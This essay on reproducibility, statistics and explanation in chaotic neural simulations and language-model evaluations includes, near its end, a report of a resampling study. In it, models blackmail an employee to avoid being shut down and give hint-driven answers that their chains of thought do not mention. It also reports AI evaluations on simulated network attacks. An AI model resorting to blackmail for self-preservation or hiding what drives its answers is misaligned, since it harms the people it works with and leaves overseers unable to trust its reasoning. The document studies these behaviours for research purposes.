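In practice, the method for solving the equations often causes larger errors than rounding does. Stochastic Lifestyle ran Lorenz's convection model 100 times with a standard solver at its default accuracy, adding random errors about as large as the solver's own error estimate for each step. Some runs left the correct trajectory at around t = 20, so two working solvers could disagree at t = 30. The post also warns against testing over too short a time, citing a study that trained a model on this system up to t = 10 and tested its forecasts only up to t = 15. Such a test can show that the model has learned the right equations, but not that it can forecast chaos, because errors have had too little time to grow.

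Short comparisons also miss errors whose effects take time to appear, such as a slightly wrong learning rule or a number that occasionally grows too large for the computer to store. Testers can look for some of these errors by giving a single simulated neuron or synapse an unusual input, such as two spikes at exactly the same moment.

### Reproducing one published network

*Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) applies all these methods to a network of 1,000 spiking neurons that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2006. The network's synapses change strength according to the order of spikes, and signals take 1 to 20 milliseconds to arrive. Because of these delays, some neurons form "polychronous groups", in which firing spreads from cell to cell in the same order and with the same timing each time. These groups were the main result of the original study, and the conditions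 for reproducing it were unusually good because Izhikevich had published his code.

The researchers rebuilt the network in NEST, a widely used simulator, and copied the original's connections, starting voltages and random input. The original program had found 4,305 groups. The new version produced five groups in ten runs and lacked a fast rhythm present in the original network's activity.

The researchers tested neurons and synapses separately and found four differences in how the two programs handled synapses. For example, the original processed incoming spikes at the start of each one-millisecond step and NEST processed them at the end, which made the synapses weaker. Once the researchers fixed these differences, the two programs could produce identical spikes for several simulated hours before diverging completely. The remaining cause was rounding, because one program calculated 0.04v²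 + 5v and the other calculated (0.04v + 5)v. After the researchers matched the order of every operation, NEST reproduced the whole five-hour run exactly.

The perfect copy also had the original's faults, including a time step so coarse that simulated voltages often reached about 1,000 millivolts, far above what a real neuron produces.

Pauli and colleagues then ran the exact copy with 100 different seeds. The network settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second in 87 runs and about 40 in the other 13. The original study had not reported the slower rhythm. They also wrote a version of the same model that used NEST's own random choices and more standard arithmetic in the synapses. That version produced the faster rhythm in only 14 runs and the slower one in 86, and they didn't find out why.

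A tester who had run each program once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Two runs of the exact copy end in different rhythms about 23 per cent of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13), so a mismatch could occur even if the programs were identical. The two different programs would also show the same rhythm in about 23 per cent of single-run comparisons (0.87 × 0.14 + 0.13 × 0.86), and the tester could miss the difference. With 100 runs of each, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 87 and 14.

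The number of groups depended even more on the time step. The network had about 4,300 groups with the original arithmetic, and 13,000 when the researchers calculated the voltages more accurately but still allowed spikes only once per millisecond. It had 151 when they used steps of 0.1 milliseconds for both voltages and spikes. All three versions averaged around three spikes per second, so a test based on firing rates would have missed the problem. Pauli and colleagues conclude that most of the reported groups came from forcing spikes to occur at the same moment.

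The program that counted the groups had errors as well, and a corrected version found about twice as many. The count depended on a seemingly arbitrary rule that a group's longest chain must have at least seven steps. It was 27,116 with a minimum of five steps, 4,305 with seven, and 608 with ten.

### Comparing activity statistics

Matching every operation is rarely practical. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* explains that researchers can often compare simulators only statistically, because the simulators use different algorithms and number formats, and chaotic networks amplify even the smallest deviations.

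Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, made such a comparison for the same Izhikevich model, using a C program and a version for SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate spiking neurons. The SpiNNaker version used a less flexible number format. To avoid mistaking the difference between the two rhythms for one between the machines, they took the synapse strengths from five moments in a single run. They switched learning off, gave both systems the same connections and input, and recorded 60 seconds of activity from each starting point.

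For each measure, they calculated the effect size

d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages on the two systems and σ is the typical spread among neurons, or among pairs of neurons. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect sizes changed as the researchers improved the programs:

| SpiNNaker version | Firing rate | Irregularity of spikes | Correlation between neurons |
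|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After the first major revision | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| Final version | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The first row is for one starting point, and the other two are averages over all five. In the early version, eight neurons sometimes fired 1,000 times a second for several hundred milliseconds because the voltage calculation overflowed, meaning it produced a number too large for its storage space. Fixing this and improving the arithmetic made the firing rates and correlations match well, but the spikes became too regular. The researchers traced the regularity to a second mistake, which made spikes slightly late and which neither the firing rates nor the correlations would have revealed. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, a companion paper by Trensch and colleagues, describes the repairs.

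In the final version, standard significance tests still found differences in every measure but one. But 800 excitatory neurons form 319,600 pairs, and with so many pairs even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The tests also assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't, because they share neurons. Effect size is a better guide to whether a difference matters.

The exception was the set of eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which describe how strongly groups of neurons fluctuate together. Their effect size had to be practically zero, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for 800 neurons always add up to 800 and so always average one. But the largest eigenvalue was considerably larger on SpiNNaker, which means the whole network fluctuated more strongly there.

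Gutzen and colleagues judge the final version good enough to reproduce the model's general behaviour, but not for analyses that need the same number of spike patterns. That seems right, because the purpose determines how close the match must be. A tester studying sensitivity should also compare how fast paired runs separate, because networks with similar firing statistics can differ greatly in how chaotic they are.

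### When a computed run stays near a true one

To trust the statistics of a chaotic simulation, we need some reason to think that errors in each step don't distort them. One reason is shadowing, which means that a computed trajectory stays close to some exact trajectory.

The rule "double x and drop the whole-number part" shows how this works. Suppose the computer makes an error of at most ε in each step. We can construct an exact trajectory that ends at the last computed value by working backwards. Doubling stretches small errors, which ruins forecasts, but undoing a doubling halves any difference between the exact and computed trajectories. If they differ by δ at one step, they therefore differ by at most (δ + ε)/2 at the step before. Since the difference is zero at the end, the exact trajectory stays within ε of the computed one at every step, however long the run is.

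Most systems stretch small differences in some directions and shrink them in others. Mathematicians can still prove shadowing if the rule is smooth and the stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly separate everywhere, a condition called hyperbolicity. Stochastic Lifestyle claims that a shadowing trajectory always exists, which is too strong because, as the post notes, even Lorenz's model is not hyperbolic.

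Spiking networks may violate both conditions. A rounding error can push a neuron over its threshold and produce a spike that occurs in no nearby exact trajectory. In sparse chaos, instability also comes in short bursts, so a perturbation along a given direction may grow at one moment and shrink at the next. Shadowing may still hold in a particular simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

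Even an exactly computed trajectory can have misleading statistics. Binary arithmetic carries out the doubling rule without rounding error, yet x eventually runs out of digits and stays at zero. The practical check is to repeat a simulation with smaller steps and greater precision and see whether its statistics stay the same. The number of polychronous groups changed under this check.

### Behaviour as a frequency

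Testers of language models usually want to know how often a model does something, such as solving a task or giving a dangerous answer. Sampling and rounding can change the answer from one run to the next, so each run is like a random draw with an unknown probability p of failure.

Suppose a model completes 300 independent runs without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

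p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a network completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. For n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. These bounds can be weak for a widely used system. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the 300-run test 97 per cent of the time but still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

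When some runs succeed and others fail, the interval for the success rate has both a lower and an upper limit. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model.

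The standard exact method keeps every success rate for which results at least as high as the observed one, and results at least as low, each have at least a 2.5 per cent chance. This gives a range of about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 of 10 and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 of 10, and the two ranges overlap widely. Assigning the nine successes at random among all 20 attempts would produce a difference of three or more successes between the two groups of ten 37 per cent of the time. These results alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better at this attack. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each version.

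Overlapping ranges don't show that the versions are equally good either. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which gives more information per attempt than success or failure alone. The earlier version averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time.

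Ten attempts are enough for some questions, because a single success shows that the model can complete the attack. An attacker who fails may also be able to try again. If the true success rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

### How many runs a benchmark needs

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so it varies less between runs than the result on a single task, but it still varies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 software repair tasks to agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps. They ran every combination of three models, two sets of tools and two temperature settings ten times. The same agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't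 remove the variation.

Many researchers run each agent only once and report improvements of two or three points. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a three-point improvement could easily be luck. With ten runs of each agent, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Some differences are much too large to be luck. For example, with one set of tools, the model DeepSWE solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero.

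An average score also does not show how consistent an agent is. With the other set of tools, DeepSWE solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average. If every task had this same chance of success, the agent would solve 88 per cent of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5 per cent all five times. It actually solved 52.9 per cent at least once and 15.5 per cent all five times. The agent could therefore solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting such figures along with the average, and working out in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement.

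*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends repeated independent runs before declaring one system better. In one example, the difference between two methods shrank to 0.0035, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, so the methods might have been equally good. Official guidance is still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover how to interpret results or test agents.

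### Runs that are not independent

The 1 per cent bound assumes 300 independent runs. If the tester fixes the seed and the order of the arithmetic, all 300 runs of the same prompt will be identical and will give no more information than one run. This setup works well for finding a programming error, but it can't be used to estimate how often something happens.

A less obvious problem arises when the tester wants a failure rate across many prompts but uses only 30 prompts, ten times each. Runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The number of independent runs that they are worth is roughly

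n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per prompt, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes measuring ρ to separate the difficulty of tasks from the inconsistency of an agent. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 5 per cent. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. When no run fails, ρ cannot be estimated because the results do not vary, so a cautious tester should count only the 30 prompts.

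Error bars need the same correction. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing language models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that ignore such grouping. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent runs, so if the correct error is three times as large, the runs give only as much precision as a ninth as many independent runs would.

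AISI accounts for the grouping of runs by task when it estimates how long a task models can complete. It randomly draws tasks from its results, draws runs within each task, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates reflects variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), instead fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and how much each source of variation contributes.

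### Learning from weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have long used groups of runs, called ensembles, to find out how uncertain a particular forecast is. They run their model dozens of times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the day's measurements. If nearly all the runs predict rain on Thursday, rain is likely. If the runs soon disagree, the atmosphere is in a state that is hard to forecast.

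An average over all days would hide this difference, just as an average over all of a network's states would hide differences between those states. Suppose a tester stops an agent halfway through a task, saves its text and files, and lets it continue 50 times from there. The agent might succeed in 49 of 50 continuations from one saved state, but in only 25 of 50 from another. The average success rate is 74 per cent, but someone who knows which state the agent has reached can make a much better forecast. Repeating this test at several points in a run could also show when the outcome becomes nearly certain. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, so early states would be good ones to test first.

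Weather forecasters check their ensembles by collecting the occasions when 70 per cent of the runs predicted rain and seeing whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those occasions. If the starting states differ by less than the measurement errors, the runs will agree too closely and the forecasts will be overconfident. The same can happen with a simulated brain circuit if the experimenter varies the starting voltages but ignores the unreliability of its synapses.

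### What more runs cannot show

Repeating a test does not show how the network behaves on inputs the tester never tried. A failure rate below 1 per cent applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Users may write other kinds of prompts, and an attacker can search for the few that make the model fail. If a certain phrase always causes a failure but appears in none of the test prompts, rerunning those prompts will never reveal the failure.

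The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so the success rate could be higher with more tokens. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the rate could be lower against a well-defended company.

Retraining creates a different network. Even if only the seed changes, the new network can get different questions wrong while its average score stays the same. Repeated runs of the old network can't measure that variation, so a tester who wants to know how reliable a training method is must train several networks and test each one. A developer who releases new weights under an old name must also repeat the tests on the new weights.

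## Whether an unpredictable run can still be explained

Repeated runs can show how often a network fails, but people usually also want to know why a particular failure happened. A run that nobody could have predicted can still have an explanation. One example is the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part". If x is above one half after 49 steps, the reason is that the fiftieth binary digit of the starting value was a 1, and changing any other digit would have made no difference. This explanation is short and complete, but someone who had measured only 49 digits could not have used it to predict the result.

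In a brain circuit or a language model, an event late in a run usually depends on a huge number of details at once, rather than on one digit of the starting state. That makes it much less clear which details belong in an explanation.

### Explanation as a late prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, tied explanation closely to prediction. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury level drops at first, because the glass warms sooner and expands, making more room for the mercury. The level then rises, because the mercury warms too and expands more than glass does. Anyone who knows the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion, and knows that a glass tube of mercury was put in hot water, can deduce the drop and the rise.

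On their account, an explanation is a deduction of the event from true statements that include at least one general law. Someone who had the same statements beforehand could have predicted the event. They conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. Philosophers later named this claim the symmetry thesis. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

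Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* recounts how critics attacked the thesis in the following decades. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains the past without predicting the future. His best-known example is paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. Only people with syphilis develop it, so the infection seems to explain a patient's paresis, but most infected people never develop it, so no doctor could have predicted it. Hempel replied that the infection alone is therefore not an adequate explanation. Both have a point, because the infection explains why this patient developed paresis and an uninfected neighbour did not, but not why other infected people never developed it.

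Cleland's *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* supports Scriven's side with evidence from how scientists study single past events. They often accept a hypothesis about such an event without any successful prediction, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed.

Chaos doesn't settle the dispute in Scriven's favour, because Hempel and Oppenheim require only that the explanation would have allowed a prediction if someone had had it in time. A simulated network meets this condition. Its weights, update rule and saved starting state together imply every later spike, and running the program deduces them. Nobody has a living brain's state in time, but that is a limit on measurement. Caves and Schack, in *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos*, treat unpredictability as missing information, which an observer gains by learning what happened. A full recording of a run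 therefore supplies the information the forecaster lacked.

Such a deduction is weak because it explains everything in the same way. In the example network of 10,000 units, a forecast ten seconds ahead requires each unit's starting activity to 217 decimal places, or more than two million digits in total, and the explanation must include all of them. The same kind of list would "explain" a seizure or an uneventful minute, and a doctor could not learn from it what to change.

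According to the entry on chaos in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that laws could play any role in explaining chaotic behaviour. For artificial networks this seems wrong, because the update rule is an exact law that holds at every step. But deducing a network's behaviour from that law doesn't show which conditions matter.

Successful prediction isn't enough for explanation either. Douglas gives the example of a falling barometer, which predicts rain but doesn't cause it. Similarly, a linear network driven by noise correctly predicts the covariances of a chaotic network with the same couplings, but it doesn't explain them, because the chaotic network receives no noise.

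Douglas proposes that a scientific explanation should help people make new, testable predictions, though she doesn't want to revive the symmetry thesis. Her standard is more useful for chaotic networks, because the predictions can be about what would happen if someone changed an input or removed a connection, and need not concern the trajectory.

### Sensitivity and the lack of a shortcut

A run can also be hard to forecast because there is no known way to find its outcome faster than carrying out every step. Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible and holds that many systems with simple rules are like this. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) similarly defines a large-scale pattern as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting state and the rules, but only by simulation.

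This obstacle has nothing to do with chaos as such, as the map x → 4x(1 − x) shows. Any starting value between 0 and 1 can be written as sin²θ for some angle θ. One step of the map then gives

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sinθ cosθ)² = sin²(2θ)

Each step just doubles the angle, so after n steps

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

The map is unpredictable from imperfect data, even though an exact formula gives its thousandth value without the 999 before it. Any error in θ is multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, so getting that value right to two decimal places requires knowing θ to about 303 places.

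A run can also withstand small disturbances and still be hard to predict. A computer with error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit, so the flip does not change the run. Yet for many programs, the only known way to find the output is to run them. A faster computer helps then, but a more precise measurement does not. Greedy text generation is closer to this case for someone who has the exact prompt, the weights and the order of the arithmetic, because they lack only the result of the computation. A neuroscientist with an unlimited computer would still not know the state of the brain.

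*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Jessica Wilson's objection that "derivable only by simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge, not a feature of the world. Bedau answers that the complexity lies in the network of causes itself, whether or not anyone tries to derive anything from it. He may be right in principle, but his answer is hard to apply because failing to find a derivation is weak evidence that none exists. For example, Clark thought the full Lyapunov spectrum of a random network was out of reach until he derived it in 2026.

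Some patterns in neural networks can be derived without running the network. Mean-field theory, for example, gives the memory time of a typical unit. But nobody has derived why Izhikevich's 2006 network settled into a fast rhythm in 87 of 100 runs and a slow one in the other 13, so for now that pattern counts as weakly emergent.

Bedau argues in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that weakly emergent patterns have a certain explanatory autonomy, so an explanation can refer to the pattern without listing the small events that make it up. For example, if a rhythm persists through many changes to individual spikes, it may explain why a neuron tends to fire at certain moments better than any list of earlier spikes could.

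### Patterns instead of paths

Some philosophers think that a science of chaos shouldn't try to explain single trajectories. The publisher's description of Kellert's *In the Wake of Chaos* (1993) contrasts an interest in patterns and in models of how things happen with the traditional concern for discrete facts and events. In *A Philosophical Evaluation of the Chaos Theory "Revolution"*, Kellert calls chaotic behaviour "manifestly intelligible" and warns that the everyday meaning of "chaos" suggests the opposite.

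The random rate network supports his view. A few lines of algebra explain why its silent state becomes unstable when the coupling strength g passes 1, and this explanation holds for almost any choice of random weights. From the algebra we can also work out what would have to change to make the network silent again, which we could not learn from any list of activations.

Peter Smith defended a similar view in *Explaining Chaos* (1998) against the objection that chaotic models seem to explain real behaviour by something that doesn't exist. The equations of many chaotic systems have a strange attractor, whose structure repeats at ever smaller scales without end, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measurements of real systems show repeating structure over two or three scales at most. Smith answered that the infinite detail is a by-product of a simple process that repeatedly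 stretches a set of states and folds it back on itself. Stretching separates neighbouring states and folding keeps them within bounds, and both can occur in a real system even if the finest detail doesn't exist there.

Jeffrey Koperski criticised this answer for giving up realism about central parts of the explanation. The worry seems small for simulated networks, at least for averages. Clark's theory closely matched his simulations even though a computer cuts off the fine structure at the last stored digit.

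A more serious complaint is that Kellert and Smith answer a different question from the one people often ask. The family of a patient who had a seizure on Tuesday wants to know why it happened that day. A theory of how seizures arise may be all anyone can offer, but it doesn't explain why this one happened when it did.

The theory can sometimes explain why the question has no useful answer. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven says that one of the proper tasks of fundamental theory is to predict when prediction is impossible. The formula for the prediction horizon is an example, since we can use it to predict when other forecasts will fail.

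### How the past becomes irrelevant

Errors grow in many systems that aren't chaotic. If a clock runs one second a day too fast, its reading is eventually useless. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, therefore asked what kind of unpredictability is peculiar to chaos. She defines chaos through a property called mixing. Let A be an event at the start, such as x lying in some interval, and let B be an event n steps later. In a mixing system,

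P(B | A) → P(B) as n → ∞

The left side is the probability of B for someone who knows that A happened, and the right side is its probability for someone who knows nothing about the start. As n grows, the two become equal. Werndl concludes that, for predicting any event, whatever happened long enough ago is approximately irrelevant to its probability.

Under the doubling rule, the first ten binary digits of x are of no use for predictions from the tenth step on. Suppose instead that the rule adds 0.1234 at each step and drops the whole-number part. If we know that x starts in an interval of width one thousandth, we can always place it in an interval of the same width at later steps, so the original measurement never loses its value.

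The past is also irrelevant in a series of coin tosses, so this property distinguishes chaos only from other deterministic behaviour. Werndl's question can fairly be read as being about that distinction. Mixing also isn't quite equivalent to having a positive Lyapunov exponent, because some systems mix even though nearby states separate more slowly than exponentially. A must also be an event with nonzero probability. The exact starting state, known to infinitely many digits, never becomes irrelevant, because in a deterministic system it fixes everything that follows.

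### When every spike makes a difference

One natural way to explain a single event is to name its cause, and a common test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. David Lewis based an influential theory of causation on this test in 1973. In a chaotic network, far too many things count as causes under this test.

In Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation of a million neurons, removing one spike eventually changed the activity of every neuron. Suppose we want to know why a certain neuron fired in a certain millisecond, two seconds into a run. If it fires about 2.5 times a second, it has roughly a 0.25 per cent chance of firing in any given millisecond. If one spike is removed from the first second, the altered run should be practically unrelated to the original by the two-second mark, so the neuron has only that 0.25 per cent chance of firing in the same millisecond. For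 about 99.75 per cent of the roughly 2.5 million spikes in the first second, then, the neuron would not have fired when it did if that spike had been missing. Adding a spike where some neuron could have fired but didn't would usually have prevented the firing too.

The result changes if we describe the event more loosely, for example by asking why the neuron fired at least once in ten seconds. At 2.5 spikes a second, it was almost certain to do so with or without any particular earlier spike.

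For descriptions in between, the test can reflect how common an outcome is rather than what any particular spike did. Suppose that, in the network with two rhythms, changing one early spike redraws the rhythm in the same way as a new seed. Without that spike, a run that ended in the slow rhythm would have had an 87 per cent chance of ending in the fast one, while a run that ended in the fast rhythm would have had only a 13 per cent chance of ending differently. By this test, the slow rhythm depends on most of the early spikes and the fast one on few of them, simply because the slow rhythm is rarer.

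Another test is whether the spike made the event more likely. In a network that mixes, the probability of a sufficiently late event hardly depends on whether a particular neuron fired long before. So no early spike passes this test, although nearly every one passes Lewis's test as a cause of the late event. Both results can hold because each early spike helped determine which of countless possible runs took place, without making runs with the event more likely as a group.

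### Causes that hold across runs

If single early spikes explain so little, researchers can instead try to explain a class of outcomes. For example, they could explain why the network ever settles into the slow rhythm by referring to its delays and synapses, which are the same in every run. But a class can include runs with different causes. A model's wrong answer may come from misreading the question or from an arithmetic error, and a single explanation of "wrong answers" would fit neither case well.

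Another remedy is to measure changes in probability directly. The experimenter runs the network many times with C and many times without it, and compares how often E happens:

Δ = P(E | C imposed) − P(E | C prevented)

With 100 runs on each side and a probability near one half, Δ has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so measuring small effects requires many more runs. This method works well for the short-term effects of a spike, such as the repeatable firing sequences in simulated turtle cortex.

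However, a spike can change the chance of E in every run even when its average effect is zero. For example, Δ is zero if the spike raises the chance of E by 20 percentage points from half of the possible states and lowers it by 20 points from the other half. Explaining a single run therefore requires estimating the effect from states close to the one that actually occurred.

One can therefore look for stable causes. The philosopher James Woodward distinguishes causal relations by how well they would hold up if the surrounding circumstances had been slightly different. To test whether C is a stable cause of an event E in a network, one can save the state before the event, disturb it slightly in 50 ways, and check each time whether C still leads to E and whether removing C still prevents E. In the simulated rat cortex, the thalamic input passes such a test for the neurons that responded reliably,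 so the touch of a whisker explains their spikes.

I don't think every cause has to be stable, since a rare coincidence can really bring something about. But an explanation that someone wants to act on should identify a stable cause. A doctor can't use the fact that one spike among millions would have postponed a seizure by rearranging the rest of the brain's activity. If an event has no stable cause, the right answer is that nothing in particular made it happen, beyond the conditions that made such events possible.

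### A complete description without understanding

A trained network can be hard to explain even without chaos. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the operations on them.

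Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, and any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Image classifiers seem to be more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet. The networks could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to interpret.

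They argue that this is because most of the information in the weights comes from the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no short formula contains such facts. They therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, its learning rule and the goal of its training, all of which fit on a few pages. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns.

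The difficulty of summarising a network's weights is separate from sensitivity to initial conditions. An image classifier isn't chaotic, but its weights are hard to summarise. A random recurrent network is chaotic, and its weights are just as hard to summarise, but a theorist can explain its averages from the single parameter g. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason why this doesn't carry over to brains. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of an animal's whole life.

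Some large networks have compact descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Researchers could recover these dimensions from the network's spontaneous activity. The paper also raises the question of how few measurements would be enough to understand a network, which seems a better question than whether understanding is possible at all.

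Networks with the same architecture, data and learning rule can disagree on about a tenth of the test images when only the random seed differs. So studying the learning rule can explain what these networks have in common, but not why one of them mistook a particular cat for a dog.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is not enough to explain the answer, because the model could have written many others from the same prompt. They keep the text up to a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and measure how often each outcome follows.

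They applied this to a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. A model working with a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle intends to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and resampled 100 continuations per sentence. They measured a sentence's importance by

importance = Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

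Here p is the probability of each outcome with the sentence in place, and p′ is its probability when the model writes something with a different meaning instead. The sum is over all outcomes and is zero if the sentence doesn't change these probabilities.

Removing a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few lines later. The researchers resampled each time the idea came back and counted the attempts needed to get rid of it, a number they call the sentence's resilience. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their importance, measured in runs where the idea never returned, was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan. If there were two equally likely outcomes, values of 0.001 to 0.003 would mean a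 shift of two to four percentage points.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements of self-preservation are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail, and that this finding challenges the idea that self-preservation drives it. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, but the second goes beyond what it can show. Deleting a sentence about survival removes the statement of a motive but doesn't change the prompt or the weights, through which the motive, if there is one, could still influence whether the model chooses blackmail.

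Plans may also look more important than they were, because the researchers measured their importance in runs where nothing like the original plan appeared later. A run without a written plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end with a threat to him, so selecting runs by what happens after the change can exaggerate a sentence's influence. Under the simpler measure, which doesn't select runs this way, all types of sentence had fairly similar importance.

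Another of their experiments shows how something can influence a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the chain, and let the model continue 100 times.

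Pasting in more sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly shifted many small decisions, such as whether to stop and reconsider, rather than acting through any single sentence. Across all the chains of thought, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. Comparing many runs revealed the cause, which would probably not have been clear from reading any one of them.

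The results also depend on how researchers edit the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other contexts, the outcome usually changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So an idea may still matter even if a handwritten sentence expressing it has no effect, because a sentence that doesn't fit the text may have little influence on what the model writes next.

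Resampling can also explain a whole class of decisions. In a study of job applications, researchers sampled 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and candidate's name, and resampled only once from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the effects within each group. The average for a group of 2,500 independent sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified made the model much more likely to reject the candidate, and mentions of irrelevant skills, such as speaking Spanish, often made rejection more likely too.

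*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025) looks for patterns in models' reasoning. It samples responses from several models, splits each response wherever the model reaches an answer, and graphs how the model moves from one answer to the next. Combining many graphs reveals common patterns, such as models' tendency to keep thinking about easy questions. The graphs describe typical reasoning, but they can't show which steps cause the answer because the method doesn't change anything in the text.

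### The same mechanism under another seed

Resampling explains the behaviour of one set of weights. Whether that explanation also applies to a network trained from another seed depends on how detailed the explanation is.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks on a few simple tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably between architectures. But the networks often had the same arrangement of fixed points, the states in which activity comes to rest, and the same transitions between them.

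In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One such task is to find the single rearrangement of a list that has the same effect as two others in succession. The networks used the same family of algorithms, but the version each one learned, and the order in which its parts developed, varied between seeds.

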